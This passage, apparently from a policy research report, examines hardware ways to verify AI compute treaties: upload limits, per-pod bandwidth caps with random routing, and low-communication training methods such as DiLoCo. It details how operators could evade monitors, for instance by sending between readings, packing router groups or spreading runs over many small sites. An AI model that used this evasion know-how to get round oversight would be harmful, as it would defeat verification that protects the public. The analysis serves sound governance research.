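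The device that enforces or measures the limit would therefore have to be outside the operator's control. Redwood Research's design has several features that would suit a verifier. Splitters on the outgoing fiber feed several independent monitors, built from different hardware so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all. The outgoing cables can carry data only at a limited rate, so the limit holds even if every monitor fails. The building has a single entrance, guards search everyone who leaves, and people inside work in groups of five and watch one another. Greenblatt concedes that metal detectors could miss storage devices that contain no metal.

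Anthropic's experience also suggests that an operator could usefully describe its normal traffic to a verifier. Anthropic reports that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Under an agreement, an operator could declare its outgoing data flows by purpose and size, and the verifier could use the taps to check the declaration.

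Operators may accept outbound limits more readily than other forms of monitoring, since the same device protects their model weights from theft. But if developers no longer had to fear that rival states would steal their weights, they might feel safer about racing ahead, an objection that a later reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considers reasonable. The objection is weaker if the limits are part of an agreement to slow down.

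Even a very low limit restricts only the movement of large files. Greenblatt points out that a thief who could not remove the weights might instead run the model on the hacked servers. An operator with a secretly trained model could do the same, sending it questions and receiving answers through the links meant for customers. To catch this, the verifier would have to check that the answers came from a declared model.

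## Capping bandwidth so that large training runs become impractical

An agreement could also cap the bandwidth of each pod inside the building. The verifier would then only have to confirm that the cap works and that no other link bypasses it, rather than classify traffic.

A bandwidth cap slows training but does not make it impossible. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to slow it by a factor of about 100, which would stretch a three-month training run to 25 years.

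### From the fixed set to network equipment

The idea began as a proposal for export controls. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published a working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its aim, according to the subtitle given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, was to find technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from export restrictions. One mechanism was the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips.

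A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described a similar "compute cap". It would let chips in an authorized group communicate freely but drastically limit their links to all other chips. Governments could then sell chips more widely without enabling large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) added a looser version, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

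Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment around it. This works with existing chips, and the parties can change the limit as models change. But a government that leaves the agreement can easily undo the limit by reconnecting the cables.

### How to choose the limit

The parties first set the pod size, which should be large enough to serve a model efficiently but not much larger. Scher and Thiergart choose 128 H100 chips, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training.

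The next step is to estimate the most traffic an honest pod would need. In published tests, 16 chips processed about 5,000 prompt tokens a second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips. A token from this model's vocabulary fits in 17 bits, so the pod needs

40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

or 85 KB/s coming in. Answers need only about 17 KB/s going out.

Ordinary training of the same model would need 131 GB/s in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much as honest use. To account for training methods that communicate less, Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one 100 times, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They set the cap at 125 KB/s, which leaves honest users about 50 percent headroom and slows even this reduced-communication training by a factor of 105.

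These numbers are only illustrative, and faster hardware has already made them outdated. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips can process 450,000 prompt tokens a second, which would need nearly eight times the bandwidth that the 2024 cap allows, even at 17 bits per token. The parties would have to recalculate the limit for each new generation of chips.

Incoming and outgoing traffic could also have separate caps. A pod that mostly generates long answers needs little incoming traffic, and one that mostly processes long documents needs little outgoing traffic. Pods that train together must both send and receive gradients, so the tighter cap limits how fast they can train.

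A cap also needs an averaging period. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, for example, applies to the average over 60 seconds, so a pod could send up to 7.5 GB in one burst and then nothing for the rest of the minute. A longer period accommodates services with more irregular traffic and helps a cheater little, because the total volume allowed over time stays the same.

Finally, the operator needs an approved way to load models, because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use the opening to exchange a full update, but about 28,000 ordinary training steps would fit between exchanges, and the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went no more than 500. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose sending models through a server that the verifier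 trusts, which would check that each model is permitted before passing it on.

Pipeline parallelism is harder to stop than the exchange of gradients, because each pod only has to pass on the intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart consider a model 128 times as deep as Llama, spread over 128 pods. If the intermediate results are 5,000 numbers per token, the cap allows 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the operator can compress the data 100 times. They note that even the higher rate is about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

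That comparison overstates the cap's effect, because the deeper model also needs far more arithmetic. If it needs 128 times as much per token, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens a second even without a cap, so the cap would slow them by a factor of only about 16. The hundredfold compression may not be achievable, but the example shows why a later design is also meant to disrupt pipelines in another way.

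### Two prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, based on their experiment with four A100 chips. If the parties want to monitor traffic without restricting it, their software raises an alert when the rate exceeds 1 MB/s or more than 2 GB crosses the link within an hour.

The limit would have stopped the training in the experiments. One ordinary run moved more than 10 TB between the two nodes, which would take at least 116 days at 1 MB/s. The inference services stayed below the limit once their models had loaded. But if the image generator had kept up its peak rate of about 700 kB/s for an hour, it would have sent 2.5 GB and triggered the volume alert.

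An operator could send data between the monitor's 15-second readings without triggering the rate alert. The volume alert closes most of this gap, and a hard limit doesn't depend on the readings at all. The software also runs on the operator's own machines, which is a more basic weakness. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and write that an average developer could falsify its reports with little effort. They see it as a way to build confidence within one country, not as protection against a rival state.

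Hardware outside the operator's control would be harder to bypass. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the company Amodo Design built a prototype that uses a programmable network card to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips. They don't give the prototype's limit or describe any attempts to bypass it. Amodo found such a card too slow for the hashing tap, but a limiter should be easier to build because it only has to count packets and hold them back.

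But the card can limit only the traffic that passes through it. The manufacturer Gigabyte lists a tray with four Nvidia chips that has four 800 Gb/s ports, one programmable network card and one ordinary 1 Gb/s port. The operator would have to disconnect the four fast ports or put limiters on them too. Even the ordinary port matters, because it can carry 125 MB/s, as much as Lucid Computing would allow for an entire rack.

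### A cap with random routing

Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, published its design in August 2026. Each pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, the company's estimate of a current frontier model's size. A device on the rack's outside connection limits traffic to 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, in each direction.

The design also controls where traffic goes. Pods can't contact each other directly. Every request passes through a router that both parties have agreed on, which sends it to a randomly chosen pod from a group of at least 100. This doesn't affect the answers users get, since every pod runs the same model, but it is a serious obstacle to pipeline training, where the results from one group of layers have to reach a pod that holds the next group.

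Lucid Computing claims that these measures would slow the training of a model ten times the size of today's frontier by a factor of at least 350. Such a model would have 60 trillion weights. At 8 bytes per weight, the data needed for training would take up 480 TB. One rack has 30.5 TB of memory, including the slower memory attached to its main processors, so the model would have to be spread over 16 racks. The slowdown is then at least

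τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Tokens per second that each pod could process without the cap | 12,000 |
| S | Number of pods that share one copy of the model | 16 |
| b | Bytes sent per token from one pod to the next | 32,768 |
| f | Share of pods that can use a given message | 1/16 |
| β | The cap, in bytes per second | 125 million |

The factor 2(S − 1) counts how often each token crosses from one pod to another, 15 times in the forward pass and 15 times in the backward pass. With these values, the result is

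12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1,510

If the operator could compress the intermediate results to a quarter of their size, training would slow by a factor of about 380, close to the claimed minimum. Nobody has shown that such compression works when training a frontier model from scratch. Without the cap, 440 racks could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in three months. The company calculates that with a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 racks would need about four years for the same run.

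Lucid Computing produced the appendix containing this analysis with an AI research tool. When the company published the design, nobody had built or attacked it, and a first version for testing was still being planned. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the router. Random routing contributes a factor of 16 to the slowdown, because a message reaches a useful pod only once in 16 attempts on average. The cap alone would slow the compressed run by a factor of only about 24.

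An operator who could choose which pods belong to which router would therefore defeat most of the protection by filling each group with pods that hold the same layers. The appendix calls this the most important remaining risk and recommends that an auditor assign pods at random and reassign them regularly, perhaps weekly. After each reassignment, the operator would have to move up to 30.5 TB into each pod, which takes 68 hours at the capped rate. That still leaves 100 hours a week for training, so the slowdown factor would rise only from 24 to about 40. Reassigning the pods every three days would leave almost no time for training.

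Random routing also works only if the sender can't find out where a request has gone before sending most of the data. Otherwise, the sender could open a request, learn which layers the pod holds, and disconnect if they are the wrong ones, wasting almost no bandwidth. To prevent this, the router would have to receive each request in full before choosing a pod, or strictly limit the size of each request.

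### Why the caps differ

The two limits proposed in 2026 differ by a factor of 125, mainly because they are meant for different amounts of work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's nodes had two chips each and handled one request every two seconds. Lucid Computing starts from a full rack working at top speed:

| Step in the estimate | Incoming traffic per rack |
|---|---|
| 450,000 prompt tokens a second, at 4 bytes each | 1.8 MB/s |
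| Allowance of three times for packaging and repeated messages | 5.4 MB/s |
| Requests with many images | Up to 60 MB/s |
| About twofold headroom | 125 MB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a group of 72 busy chips. This exceeds their 1 MB/s limit, so the limit should not be applied to whole racks. The two limits are much closer when compared per chip.

| Proposal | Pod | Cap in each direction | Cap per chip | Time to load DeepSeek's 671 GB model |
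|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 chips | 0.125 MB/s | 0.001 MB/s | 62 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 chips | 1 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s | 8 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 chips | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | 1.5 hours |

The proposals also aim to prevent different kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart want to prevent many pods from jointly training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that a cap has to be below hundreds of megabits per second, since researchers have already trained small models efficiently over links of 500 Mb/s. Lucid Computing's cap can be higher, at twice that speed, because its design is meant to prevent only the training of models larger than today's frontier, which do not fit into one pod.

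### What operators would give up

A tight cap makes it slow to start or replace a model. Even at 125 MB/s, a 6-terabyte model would take 13 hours to load. Lucid Computing's example pod has only 4 TB of fast storage, which is too little to keep a local copy. After a power failure, the rack would therefore be out of use for half a day unless the agreement provided a faster way to reload the model.

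AI agents would have to work differently, because many of them search the web, run code or query databases between steps. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod can only receive requests and return answers, so these tools would have to run outside it. The company calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It expects ordinary text generation to need only modest changes, but interactive debugging and research with custom software to suffer much more.

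Random routing adds computation, because the result of each tool call goes to a new pod that doesn't have the agent's KV cache. If an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens and a search adds 500, the new pod has to process all 100,500 tokens, about 200 times as many as a pod that still had the cache. A whole rack could handle only four or five such steps a second, even though the extra text fits easily under the bandwidth cap. Random assignment can also overload some pods while others are idle. Lucid Computing suggests letting a busy pod pause new requests for about ten seconds, with limits on how many pods may do so at once.

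Prefill and decode machines would have to share a pod, because one eight-chip prefill machine can send out 7.5 GB/s of KV cache, 60 times what Lucid Computing would allow for a whole rack. DeepSeek generates answers on units of 144 chips, which would not fit into a pod of 72 or 128 chips, so the company would have to rearrange its service or negotiate a larger pod.

Images are a problem mainly under the tighter caps. If an image is 1 MB, Scher and Thiergart's limit would let a pod of 128 chips send one every eight seconds, while Lucid Computing's would allow 125 a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and overseeing the rest more closely. They acknowledge that blocking images and other large outputs would be costly.

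### Models that fit inside one pod

Capping a pod's outside links cannot stop training that stays entirely within the pod. The pod's memory limits the size of the model an operator could train this way, since training commonly needs 8 to 16 bytes per weight. The table leaves out the memory needed for intermediate results, so the true maximum sizes are somewhat smaller. It assumes that the H100s achieve the speed Scher and Thiergart use and that the racks reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

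| Pod | Fast memory | Largest model | Time for DeepSeek-V3's training | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100 chips | 10 TB | 0.6–1.3 trillion weights | 2 years | 62 years |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.5 TB | 0.8–1.7 trillion weights | 4 months | 11 years |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 chips | 20.7 TB | 1.3–2.6 trillion weights | 80 days | Over 6 years |

The memory limit is weakening. According to VRLA Tech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Architecture Explained*, the newest rack also has 54 TB of slower memory attached to its main processors. If an operator could use this memory efficiently, the rack's combined 75 TB would be enough to train a model with more than 9 trillion weights, which is above Lucid Computing's estimate for today's frontier models. The main obstacle would then be training time. Smaller pods would help, but a pod has to be large enough to serve the biggest permitted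 model.

Lucid Computing says its analysis doesn't cover models that fit into one pod, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done within a single pod. It leaves these to a second phase, in which the verifier would re-run samples of the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the related concern that a developer could split a large training run into many smaller tasks, each of which obeys the limit on its own cluster.

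The cap and the router probably would not keep such smaller models from being trained efficiently across many pods, although Lucid Computing also expects them to. The low-bandwidth version of Llama's training that Scher and Thiergart wanted to prevent needs 13.1 MB/s per pod. A GB200 rack computes about 5.6 times as fast as their pod, so it would need 74 MB/s, well under the 125 MB/s cap. Random routing would hardly interfere, because every pod needs the same combined update, so no message would go to the wrong place.

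A cap of 5 MB/s, enough for a rack that handles only text, would slow this run by a factor of about 15, and a cap of 1 MB/s would slow it by a factor of 74. All three results assume that training still works with 10,000 times less communication than usual. Scher and Thiergart got that figure by multiplying the savings from two techniques, one of which researchers had tested only in fine-tuning.

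## Training methods that communicate less

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had to guess that someone might train with 10,000 times less communication than usual. Published results have since come much closer to that figure. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that at least 70 participants trained together over ordinary internet connections. Each copy of the model sent about 4,400 times less data than it would have by sending a full update at 32 bits per weight after every step, or about 2,200 times less than with the 16-bit gradients assumed in earlier sections.

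The method behind this run derives from DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. DiLoCo is a form of data parallelism for groups of chips connected by slow links.

### One round of DiLoCo

At the start of a round, all N copies of the model have the same weights, w_old. Each copy then trains alone on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, called inner steps, and exchanges nothing with the others. Afterwards copy i has its own weights, wᵢ, and calculates how far they have moved:

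Δᵢ = w_old − wᵢ

Researchers call Δᵢ a pseudo-gradient because the next step treats it like a gradient. The copies average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce, and an outer optimizer applies the result:

w_new = w_old − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Every copy starts the next round with w_new. The number α sets the size of the outer step. If α is 1, w_new is the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer normally also has momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares this step to model merging, in which developers combine the weights of separately trained models, and examines whether techniques from that field could reduce the interference between copies.

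A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as a gradient, but the copies exchange it only once every H steps, so the average traffic between them falls by a factor of H. The heavy tensor-parallel and expert traffic inside each copy does not change.

### Streaming and overlap

In plain DiLoCo, the chips wait during each exchange. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet. According to figures that Lidin and colleagues cite, the chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then waited 8.3 minutes while synchronizing, so they were idle 18 percent of the time.

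Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into groups and synchronizes one group after another while training continues. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this method and 4-bit updates together reduce the strain on bandwidth by a factor of 100. Overlapping the exchange with computation spreads the same amount of data over a longer time, which lowers the peaks. A verifier who looks for short, strong bursts may therefore no longer find them, although the total number of bytes over several hours is unchanged.

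Some newer versions also relax the rule that all copies must synchronize together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets each group of chips run at its own pace. The method combines updates once enough groups have reported, and gives more weight to groups that processed more tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights, trained this way across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, matched the quality of training in a single data center with 236 times less bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate mixing, which keeps the copies close but not identical. Both approaches weaken a clue to ordinary training, which is that every copy exchanges data at the same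 moment.

### Compressing the updates

The copies can also make each update smaller. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits: 8 in INTELLECT-1, 4 in Streaming DiLoCo and 2 in Covenant-72B. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

Covenant-72B did both. Its software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each. Every number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block:

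64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

This is 146 times less than 32 bits, so an update for the whole model came to about 2 GB instead of 290 GB. Since the copies synchronized only every 30 steps, total communication fell by a factor of 30 × 146, or about 4,400.

Error feedback reduces the damage from discarding 98 percent of the numbers. Each copy keeps a record of what it has not sent and adds most of it to the next update, so a small correction that persists from round to round eventually grows large enough to send.

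Sparse updates also remove the limit that a ring all-reduce puts on each copy's traffic. Different copies select different numbers, so Covenant-72B did not add the updates together in transit. Each participant uploaded its own update to online storage and downloaded everyone else's. With 20 participants, each had to download up to 19 updates, or 38 GB, per round. Each participant's downloads grow with the number of participants, while its uploads stay the same size.

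### How much quality is lost

Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went as high as 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. Rahman fitted a formula to published results, which gives the share of computing that remains useful as

1 − a × log₁₀(H)

where a is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights and larger for smaller models. The loss is 7 percent at 30 steps, 10 percent at 100 and between 13 and 14 percent at 500. Training somewhat longer makes up for losses of this size. Rahman puts the cost of 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B, at only 1 percent.

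The number of copies matters more. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, in which going from one copy to eight was equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, training with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing as centralized training. Rahman's estimates are higher. For 34 copies, the simulator estimates that training needs 2.7 times as much computing, while Epoch AI's rule gives 2.0. Both figures are extrapolations, and Rahman fitted the simulator's formulas to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. The efficiency losses shrink as models grow, which favors large runs.

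A data center may hold only a few copies. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips held only two sets of experts, so the largest loss in these estimates would hardly affect a run on that scale.

Covenant-72B is the largest test of whether model quality holds up when training communication is compressed. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for Llama. The two models were trained on different data, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, so it cannot establish how much the compression reduced quality. Late in the run, progress stalled until Lidin and colleagues reduced the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI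 449*, writes that the model would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### What remains for a tap to measure

DeepSeek's model shows how much these methods narrow the gap between training and inference. With 671 billion weights and 4 bits for each, an update takes up 336 GB. If the copies synchronize every 100 steps and a step takes 10 seconds, sending the update once requires an average of

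336 GB / (100 × 10 s) ≈ 0.34 GB/s

per copy. The all-reduce multiplies this by 2 × (N − 1)/N, which is 1 for two copies and approaches 2 for many. The table compares the result with the two estimates of inference traffic from earlier: 1.4 MB/s for a pod of 72 chips that sends bare tokens, and 96 MB/s for a unit of 256 chips that sends each token in its own message.

| Training method | Sent per copy | Compared with bare tokens, 72 chips | Compared with packaged tokens, 256 chips |
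|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 bits, many copies | 268 GB/s | 190,000 times | 2,800 times |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits, two copies | 0.34 GB/s | 240 times | 3.5 times |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits, eight copies | 0.59 GB/s | 420 times | 6 times |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits, many copies | 0.67 GB/s | 480 times | 7 times |

With a threshold of ten times the packaged traffic, the verifier would easily catch ordinary training but miss every DiLoCo run in the table. With a threshold of three times, a busy day or a few large files could set off a false alarm. If only bare tokens cross the tap, a threshold of ten times normal traffic still leaves a wide margin. The DiLoCo figures are therefore a much stronger reason than the ordinary training figures to have the operator add the packaging on the users' side of the tap.

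Measuring each direction separately also helps, because a 256-chip unit receives only about 1.8 MB/s of prompts. In an all-reduce, each copy of the model receives as much data as it sends, so incoming traffic from DiLoCo would be 190 to 380 times the normal level. Uploaded images and videos would make the difference smaller, and KV caches arriving from another pod could eliminate it.

In Covenant-72B, a real training run, each participant had at least one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a round lasted about 21 minutes. Each participant uploaded 2 GB per round, an average of 1.6 MB/s. By Cankaya's figures, eight chips serving users would send about 3 MB/s of packaged answers, so the outgoing volume would not look suspicious. But each participant also downloaded 38 GB per round, an average of 30 MB/s, which is more than 500 times the 0.06 MB/s of prompts that the same chips would receive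 when serving users.

The download figure is uncertain because it doesn't fit the link speeds in the same paper. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 Mb/s per node. Only 4.4 GB could arrive in that time, so perhaps the limit applied to each chip instead of each node. Even 4.4 GB per round would be about 60 times the normal incoming traffic.

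### The two-node test with DiLoCo

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran DiLoCo on their two rented nodes to test whether their monitor would detect it. Their baseline was an ordinary training run of Llama 3.1 8B split across both nodes. In the DiLoCo run, each node independently trained its own complete copy of the model, and the nodes averaged their updates every 500 steps.

| | Baseline | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
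| Data between the nodes | Over 10 TB | About 100 GB |
| Pattern | Steady, about 2 GB/s | Silence, with occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Alert above 1 MB/s | Triggered | Triggered |

The monitor flagged the DiLoCo run because its bursts were at least 150 times the alert threshold. The volume rule, which allows 2 GB an hour, would also have flagged it, because a single update for this model is 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

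Traffic fell about 100-fold, less than might be expected from synchronizing 500 times less often. Real software can send more than the minimum, so formulas alone may underestimate traffic. The measured height of the bursts is approximate because the readings were 15 seconds apart, and the actual transfers may have been shorter and faster.

The experiment used two nodes and one small model. It shows that plain DiLoCo stands out on an otherwise almost silent link, but not what would happen on a link that carries a busy service's traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not compress the updates or spread them over time. They call their test a naive attempt at a bypass and say that further advances could bring training below the limits.

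A published run suggests how compression would affect the volume rule. Lidin and colleagues cite an earlier test of their method with an 8-billion-weight model, which synchronized about every 4.7 minutes on servers with eight H200 chips. Using Covenant-72B's format, each upload would be about 0.22 GB, or 2.8 GB an hour. That is 40 percent over the 2 GB limit, whereas a single uncompressed exchange would be eight times the limit. A fixed limit therefore needs regular review and must account for the speed of the chips behind the link.

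### Rahman's simulator

Taps can monitor only declared sites. Rahman, who works at MIRI, asks whether a developer could avoid declaring any site by spreading a training run over many small ones. Rahman starts from the strictest treaty proposal in the literature, which Scher and colleagues published in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

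The simulator assumes that each site stays just below that limit and has a home-grade internet connection of 100 Mb/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Training may take up to two years. Rahman reasons that progress in AI would be slower under a treaty, so a long run would not become obsolete as quickly as it would today. The simulator first estimates how much useful computing remains:

useful computing = total computing × efficiency

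The efficiency accounts for the losses from infrequent synchronization, compression and the number of model copies, and from compressing intermediate results if several sites share one copy. A second factor lowers the result further if the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, which is common because each copy has to fit into the memory of a small site. The final figure is the amount of well-planned, centralized computing that would produce an equally good model.

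Because the time is fixed, the results take the form of extra hardware and cost, not slower training.

| Target, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Equivalent centralized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the proposed treaty limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 60% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, a threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
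| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, pairs of sites share each copy and synchronize every three steps.

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models that match today's frontier models. The table supports the first claim better than the second. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Rahman replies that this measure undervalues small models, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run. That is reasonable for moderate cases, but the model in the last row would get 51 times as much training data as is ideal for its size.

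The simulator also favors the developer by assuming an unlimited supply of good training data and sites that always finish on time. But it could underestimate the developer if training methods improve. Rahman originally assumed 16-fold compression and raised it to 150-fold after Covenant-72B.

### Rules for small clusters

Rahman's main proposed rule change is to require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. Fifty older A100 chips have about as much computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory (4,000 GB compared with 1,280 GB), so they can hold a much larger model without exceeding a limit on computing power alone. The memory threshold would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion to 91 billion weights. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same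 quality, and the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations would rise by about half.

Rahman expects this to work mainly by making other measures more effective, since more sites require more purchases and staff, which create more chances of discovery. The other recommendations are a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary financial investigation. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies but weak against states, because a state's staff are harder for another country's program to reach.

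Rahman gives monitoring internet traffic the lowest rating and also rejects bandwidth caps, because no government could realistically slow down everyone's home connection. That objection does not apply to caps inside a declared data center, where an inspector knows which cables to limit. Based on Rahman's figures, a tight cap would probably be powerful there.

| Bandwidth per site | Hardware cost for 10²⁵ operations |
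|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

Reducing the bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mb/s makes the run about 90 times as expensive. In bytes, 10 Mb/s is 1.25 MB/s, slightly more than the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for bandwidth between nodes.

### The largest runs over the internet

As of early December 2026, Covenant-72B appears to have used the most computation of any completed training run over ordinary internet links. It processed 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, just under half the limit in the 2025 treaty proposal. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and a scoring system tested their updates and rejected poor or copied ones.

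Several demonstrations have used larger models but far less training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model with 100 billion weights whose developers stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. Its training used about 1/700 of the computing used for Covenant-72B. 0G, a company that sells decentralized AI services, says its training framework has handled a model with 107 billion weights. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration of a model with 176 billion weights on four nodes connected over the internet.

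In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans by the network behind Covenant-72B to train a successor with a trillion weights. There seems to be no public record that anyone has completed it. The network has since produced a much smaller model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

Frontier models take far more computing. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, about 140 times as many as for Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's for Grok 4. The computing used in frontier runs had been growing fivefold each year. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5,000 times as much as those decentralized runs. The developers have not published the figures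 needed to check this.

### Whether the gap will last

Epoch AI expects decentralized training to remain behind frontier training through this decade because it doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough chips. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, even with limited bandwidth. The largest active decentralized network it found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulates proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

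Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts the growth can continue that long. It also notes that large companies have little reason to train over the internet because they can afford efficient data centers.

Others expect better algorithms to close the gap. Lidin and colleagues suggest that low-bandwidth methods can scale to the largest training runs. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos developed Orion-100B, thinks such training could become cheaper than using data centers. But a leading researcher who debated the company in 2025 compared decentralized training to "fighting gravity".

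Cruz argues that DiLoCo limits model size, because every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Orion-100B avoids this limit with pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among chips. Each of its three copies ran on 16 single A100 chips, spread over five US data centers, and the software compressed the intermediate results 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 MB per transfer. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. Lucid Computing's slowdown estimate is based on only fourfold compression, so it may overstate how much pipelines would slow down. But the Orion-100B run used only 1.1 billion tokens, which is too little training to show whether the finished model would be any good.

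Epoch AI's doubts should not much reassure a verifier monitoring a declared data center, because the operator already owns the chips and has much faster links than home connections. The operator's only obstacles would be the monitoring itself and the quality losses, which Epoch AI considers modest. A treaty would not necessarily stop the methods from improving, either. Google DeepMind and Meta both research them, partly because they make it easier to reuse older chips and to keep training when hardware fails.

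## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

DiLoCo and similar methods mostly reduce the traffic of pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing in this phase is ordinary inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that the contrast behind their bandwidth limit holds mainly for pretraining that updates every weight, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

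### From rollouts to new weights

A rollout is an answer, or a sequence of actions, that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Machines called generators produce rollouts for a batch of tasks. A scorer grades them, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and sends the new weights to the generators. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain that pretraining uses fixed data, while in reinforcement learning the generators must keep producing new rollouts because the model keeps changing.

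A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores within the group. If rollout i has score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

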